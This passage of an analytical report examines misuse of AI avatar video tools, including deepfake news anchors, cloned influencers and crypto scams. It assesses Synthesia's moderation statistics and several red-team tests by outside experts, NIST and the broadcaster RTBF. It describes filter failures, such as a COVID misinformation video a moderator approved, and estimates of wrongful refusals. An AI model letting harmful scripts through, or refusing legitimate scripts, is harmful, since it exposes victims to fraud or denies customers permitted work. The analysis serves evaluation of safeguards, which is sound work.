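The footage doesn't show whether the scammers used HeyGen's software themselves. Serrano noticed that they had copied Xu's clothes and background from a video on HeyGen's homepage, and that the Xu in that video was already an avatar made with HeyGen's software. A scammer could have downloaded the video and used another company's tool to change the voice and lips.

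Xu's case also differs from those of the cloned women. Loiek never agreed to any avatar, so the failure in her case was in establishing consent to being copied. Xu had agreed to an avatar and was displaying it on his homepage, but he hadn't agreed to the cryptocurrency script, which makes his case closer to those of Synthesia's actors. HeyGen also said it had removed certain avatars from its public library as a precaution, but didn't say whether Xu's was among them.

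### Later cases, and the other three companies

No known misuse case has been traced to D-ID, Hour One or Colossyan. This is weak evidence in their favour, because reporters mostly started with a strange video or an upset victim and worked back to the software. A dedicated search for misuse of these three companies' tools, especially Hour One's and Colossyan's, might well find some cases.

Nor is there a known case from 2025 or 2026 that anyone has traced to any of the five. There has been no shortage of misuse, and the audiences are now much larger:

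- In August 2025, Mantzarlis (2025), in *Dozens of TikTok accounts use AI avatars of real journalists*, described a fake of the news anchor Enrique Acevedo warning that a secret American law allowed the government to abduct children. One account posted it nineteen times, moving the date so that the law was always about to take effect. One version reached 3.7 million views.
- In March 2026, Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026) reported on fake newscasts praising Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez. The network behind them had more than 47 million YouTube views in a single month.
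- In July 2026, the German research group CeMAS found 47 YouTube channels on which avatars discussed politics, according to Frühwirth (2026), in *This Expert Does Not Exist*. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) puts their audience at more than 7.5 million views.
- In November 2026, Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, described 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used real influencers' faces to stir up anger about the trade war between Canada and the United States. Their videos had 22.1 million plays.

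The published summaries of these investigations don't name the video software, so they don't show whether any of the videos came from the five companies.

One of the accounts in Steel took 21 seconds of video of the American influencer Ashley Hetherington talking about dating and looped it under a script about Canadian job losses. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, her hair and eyes closely matched the original (correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, where 1 means identical), but her mouth matched much less well (0.61) because software had redrawn it. The comparison shows whose face the network stole and which part it altered, but not which of the many lip-syncing tools it used.

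### Why the number of cases can't rank the companies

Synthesia has three firmly traced cases of misuse, HeyGen has one, plus two doubtful ones, and D-ID, Hour One and Colossyan have none. These counts do not show that Synthesia is the most dangerous of the five.

A stock avatar is easy to trace. Synthesia displayed its actors on a public web page, so anyone who saw Noah reading the news could look for him there. Copies of a private person are harder to trace because that person's face isn't in any company's catalogue. Loiek found out about hers only because her followers saw them, and the link to HeyGen depends on a watermark. If the sellers had paid for a plan without one, or cropped the picture, the copies might never have been linked to HeyGen. So if two companies had the same number of abuses, more would become known at the one whose customers misuse stock avatars than at the one whose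 customers copy strangers.

The number of cases traced to a company also depends on how open the company is. Graphika had concluded that Synthesia was "almost certainly" involved, and this became nearly certain when Synthesia confirmed it and banned the customers. If a company ignored reporters' questions, its cases would remain in doubt and its record would look better as a result.

A company with more customers will probably also have more dishonest ones, and journalists get a better story out of a well-known company. After the first Synthesia stories, reporters also knew to check Synthesia when another odd newsreader appeared. Comparing the companies fairly would require knowing how many videos each had made and what share of them anyone had examined.

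What counts as one incident is arbitrary. The AI Incident Database gives Wolf News its own entry, although it consisted of two videos that hardly anyone saw. The four women cloned with HeyGen's and ElevenLabs' tools share a single entry, although one of them, Loiek, appears in dozens of videos.

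## How well the safeguards work: company figures and outside tests

Traced cases of misuse show only the failures that somebody noticed. Since May 2025, Synthesia has also published an annual report, Futuresafe, with some figures on how many videos it refused to make. A few outsiders have tested its filters too. Nearly all of this evidence is about Synthesia, and much of it comes from the company itself.

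### Synthesia's refusals

*Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026) compares the company's 2025 figures with those for 2024. The 2024 appeal figures come from Voica's post on the first Futuresafe report.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items that software reviewed | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Software removals | 314,403 (4.8%) | 841,957 (7.3%) |
| Items that humans reviewed | 792,586 | 382,792 or 441,086 |
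| Human removals | 138,692 (17.5%) | 70,272 (18.4% or 15.9%) |
| Appeals | just over 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Successful appeals | 21.5% | about 31% |

Synthesia checks scripts before it renders anything, so a "removal" presumably means, in most cases, that it refused to make the video.

The software's removal rate rose from 4.8% in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025. A good part of that rise reflects work that moved from people to software, rather than much stricter filters or much worse behaviour by customers. Human moderators removed only half as many items in 2025 as in 2024. If everything they saw had already gone through the software, then software and humans together removed about 6.9% of all items in 2024 and 7.9% in 2025. The combined rate therefore rose by one percentage point, compared with 2.5 points for the software alone.

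Possible reasons for the remaining point include stricter filters and more dishonest customers. The figures count items, not people or projects. A customer who rewrites a rejected script three times before giving up may account for four removals, so Synthesia's removal of 912,229 items in 2025 doesn't mean that as many people tried to make something harmful.

Voica gives two different totals for human review in 2025. He first writes that manual review "handled" 382,792 items, and a paragraph later that the volume "reaching" human review was 441,086. He gives the same 70,272 removals both times and doesn't explain the gap of 58,294. Some items may have reached the queue but not been reviewed, or the larger total may include appeals, though there were only 12,450 of those, too few to explain the whole gap.

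The discrepancy is small next to 11.58 million, but it affects one comparison. Human reviewers rejected a slightly larger share of what they saw than in 2024 if the smaller total is correct, but a smaller share if the larger total is. It is therefore unclear whether the cases that reached them had become worse.

Either way, people now review a much smaller share of items. They reviewed about one for every eight the software processed in 2024, and at most one for every 26 in 2025. Voica says this is the plan, with software handling the obvious cases and people concentrating on appeals and difficult judgements.

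### Wrongful refusals

Synthesia reversed about 1,200 refusals on appeal in 2024 and about 3,900 in 2025, so by its own judgement it had wrongly refused at least that many items.

Total removals doubled, and customers appealed against about 1.2% of them in the first year and 1.4% in the second. The appeals process was still new in August 2024, so the 2024 figure may cover only part of the year. For both reasons, the increase in appeals doesn't show that customers had become angrier.

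About 98% of removals were not appealed, so it is unclear how many of those were wrong. If Synthesia had got 31% of all its removals wrong, it would have wrongly refused about 283,000 items in 2025. That is almost certainly too high, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But people don't always appeal refusals they disagree with. Synthesia says it answers appeals within 48 hours, and someone who needs a training video the same day will probably just rewrite the sentence. The true number of wrongful refusals is probably between 3,900 and 283,000, a range too wide to be very useful. Synthesia could narrow it by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of refused scripts.

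Voica writes that a 31% success rate for appeals is "the distribution we would expect" from a system that catches real violations but lets customers correct its errors. Almost any percentage would fit that description. The rate was 21.5% a year earlier, and it may have risen because the filters became worse at telling harmless scripts from harmful ones, because reviewers became more generous, or because customers learned which refusals were worth contesting. Synthesia decides the appeals itself, so the rate would change if the company became more or less lenient, even if the filters stayed the same.

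### Harmful videos that got through

None of these figures measure how many harmful videos Synthesia made. When the filter wrongly approves a script, the company records it as approved, along with millions of harmless scripts.

Synthesia approved roughly 10.7 million items in 2025, but its published figures don't show how many were harmful. It would have made about 10,700 harmful videos if one in a thousand approved items was harmful, and about eleven if one in a million was. Even a very low rate can matter, since the Venezuelan "House of News" channel reached several hundred thousand views with only five videos.

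Estimating how many harmful scripts were approved would require rereading a large random sample of approved scripts. If one in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer would need to read about 100,000 to find ten. Synthesia has a legitimate reason not to invite outsiders to do this, because its customers include banks and defence organisations, which wouldn't want strangers reading their scripts. It could still do the review internally and publish the result.

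Synthesia also terminated 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025, or one for every 1,160 removals. This low rate could mean that most refusals affect ordinary customers who wrote something clumsy, or that Synthesia is slow to close accounts. The figure may not include customers whom Synthesia banned after a single serious violation.

It is unclear whether HeyGen, D-ID, Colossyan or Hour One has ever published comparable figures. Even if they had, removal rates would be weak evidence of which company was safer. A lower rate at HeyGen could mean that its filters were weaker, that its customers asked for less prohibited content, or that it counted differently.

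### The switch to Cinder

Synthesia built its own moderation tools until June 2026, when it announced that it would also use moderation software from Cinder. Cinder's classifiers check each script before rendering. An AI agent then rechecks every automated decision, gathers context, and passes the case to a human reviewer only if it needs judgement. Synthesia uses the reviewers' decisions to retrain the system.

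If human reviewers mostly see scripts that the software can't classify with confidence, their corrections will do little to help it detect the harmful scripts it approves with high confidence. Reviewers could catch some of those by also checking a random sample of approved scripts, but Voica doesn't mention whether they do.

Language coverage may be another gap. Cinder's classifiers support more than 100 languages without extra work, according to The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026), while Synthesia advertises videos in more than 160. Synthesia's own classifiers may well cover the rest. All the published figures date from before the partnership, so there is no evidence yet on whether Cinder has improved moderation.

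### A test that Synthesia arranged

Testers who submit scripts they know to be harmful can count how many get through. Synthesia arranged a test like this with an outside firm, Risky Business Solutions, that ended in July 2024. Two experts, a former National Security Agency analyst and someone who had worked on influence operations for the US Air Force, spent a month trying to make harmful videos. They chose what to try, though they were working with the company.

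Voica (2024), in *Navigating the complexities of content moderation*, reports that Synthesia stopped every attempt to make polarising news-style content or dubious cryptocurrency promotions, and banned accounts that tried to make bullying material. One video containing COVID-19 misinformation got through, but no more harmful videos did after experts tested that area harder.

The filter missed one script, but Voica doesn't say how many the experts submitted, so the failure rate is unknown. One miss would be 5% of 20 scripts or 0.2% of 500. This is also Synthesia's summary of a test it commissioned, although a company that only wanted publicity could have left the failure out.

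The failure happened because a human moderator mistakenly approved the COVID-19 video after the software had correctly flagged it. Synthesia's move towards automation, with less human review, therefore won't necessarily make its moderation worse. But one case can't settle whether software or human review is better overall, and moderators are still supposed to understand context that software misses.

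The experts also found two refusals confusing. In one, Synthesia rejected a factually accurate video about current affairs and cited its misinformation policy, when the real reason was that only news organisations could use stock avatars for reporting. Voica accepted that the message should have been clearer. Dana would have received much the same message if the council really had voted to close the clinic, because Synthesia would have told her that her true bulletin was misinformation.

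According to Voica, the testers saw other AI platforms leave accounts open after extreme violations and refund people who had tried to make harmful content. Synthesia doesn't give such refunds. Voica doesn't name the other platforms, so his account isn't evidence against HeyGen, D-ID, Hour One or Colossyan.

By then Synthesia had put 10% of its staff on trust and safety work, an increase from the four moderators it had in early 2023. In October 2024, a company spokesperson told The Guardian that its "processes and systems may not be perfect", as Futurism reported.

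### The NIST exercise and the certificates

Synthesia also took part in a public red-team exercise, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems. Voica calls it the first public exercise of its kind and says the exercise and other outside reviews "affirmed the strength and effectiveness" of Synthesia's safeguards.

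Voica doesn't give the date of the NIST exercise or the number of testers, attempts or failures, and he doesn't say who wrote the prompts. The exercise would be valuable evidence if he had included the results, because NIST has no obvious reason to favor a video company and a public exercise brings in testers the company didn't pick. The word "affirmed" is Voica's, not NIST's. Red-team exercises normally produce a list of failures, so it would be surprising if this one had found none.

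He names Responsible Innovation Labs as another outside validator. In August 2024, he described the group as the publisher of a voluntary framework of checklists and guides that Synthesia had signed up to support. Signing up did not test Synthesia's moderation, though the group may have reviewed it since then.

Synthesia's ISO certificates are more substantial. They cover information security (ISO 27001), privacy (ISO 27701) and how an organisation manages AI (ISO 42001). An auditor can confirm that Synthesia has a documented process for reviewing scripts, which is useful, but the certificates don't measure how often that process lets through a fake newsreader.

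### RTBF's comparison

The most promising test for comparing companies came from RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, which aired *IA, la fabrique à arnaques* ("AI, the scam factory") in spring 2026. For the programme, according to Voica, RTBF tested which AI video tools would make the sort of content scammers use. Synthesia refused to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist and xenophobic content, or cryptocurrency investment scams, while several other platforms made all of them.

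RTBF had good reason to pick these categories. At about the same time, Loginova, Fisk and Morimont (2026) published *Sinister Designs*, a five-month investigation by RTBF and the Kazakh outlet Vlast into a fraud network that had stolen millions of euros from people in Belgium and Germany. The scammers had used a deepfake of Fanny Jandrain, a well-known Belgian television journalist, to advertise a fake trading platform. The investigation and the programme were probably connected.

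But the only source for the test result is Synthesia's own account. The Next Web calls the result validation that "marketing cannot buy", yet its article appeared on the day of Synthesia's announcement and adds no detail about the test, so it isn't a second confirmation. The programme does seem to exist, since *Deepfakes, fausses plateformes de trading... IA, la fabrique à arnaques* (2026), a user's post on the citizen-journalism site AgoraVox, embeds a video under that title. The user's short description covers investment scams and faked public figures, but not the results for each company.

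Synthesia probably did refuse the requests, because all four categories break its written rules and it would be reckless to invent a result from a programme that Belgian viewers had just watched. But Voica gives too little detail to compare Synthesia with the other platforms. He doesn't name them, so HeyGen, D-ID and Colossyan may have failed, passed or not taken part. He also doesn't say whether RTBF used free or paid plans, which affects what a Synthesia customer may do.

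The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of attempts. If RTBF made one attempt in each of the four categories, a filter that missed 30% of harmful scripts would still have about a 24% chance of stopping all four (0.7⁴). Four refusals would therefore be weak evidence that a filter is reliable, though forty would be strong evidence. The result for the platforms that made every video is more informative, because a filter that usually works would rarely fail four times in a row.

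Scoring tools only on what they refuse is also a problem, because a company that rejected every script would get full marks. Given how many of Synthesia's customers win their appeals, a fair test would mix harmful scripts with similar-looking harmless ones, such as a real investment firm's warning about scams, and count both harmful scripts accepted and harmless ones rejected. It would also use the same scripts and similar plans for each company.

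### Reporters who copied themselves

Reporters have made avatars of themselves with HeyGen and Synthesia and described what happened. Each account covers one person.

An Axios reporter tried HeyGen in 2023. The avatar greeted the reporter's parents in the reporter's voice, using words the reporter had never spoken. A GZERO Media reporter tried Synthesia in July 2024, reading a script at a kitchen table for about ten minutes. The avatar was ready a day later. Synthesia also offered a better studio version for $1,000 a year on top of a subscription.

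These accounts show how easy the process is for an honest customer but are almost no help in judging whether it stops a dishonest one, because the person making the avatar was also the person in the footage and had plainly agreed. The day's wait at Synthesia may mean that a moderator looked at the footage, or just that the software took a long time to build the avatar.

To test a consent check properly, a reporter would have to try to copy someone else without their cooperation. The reporter could do this without harming anyone if a colleague agreed beforehand to play the victim and then refused to record any statement. RTBF may have done something like this when it asked for non-consensual deepfakes, but Voica doesn't say whose face it used.
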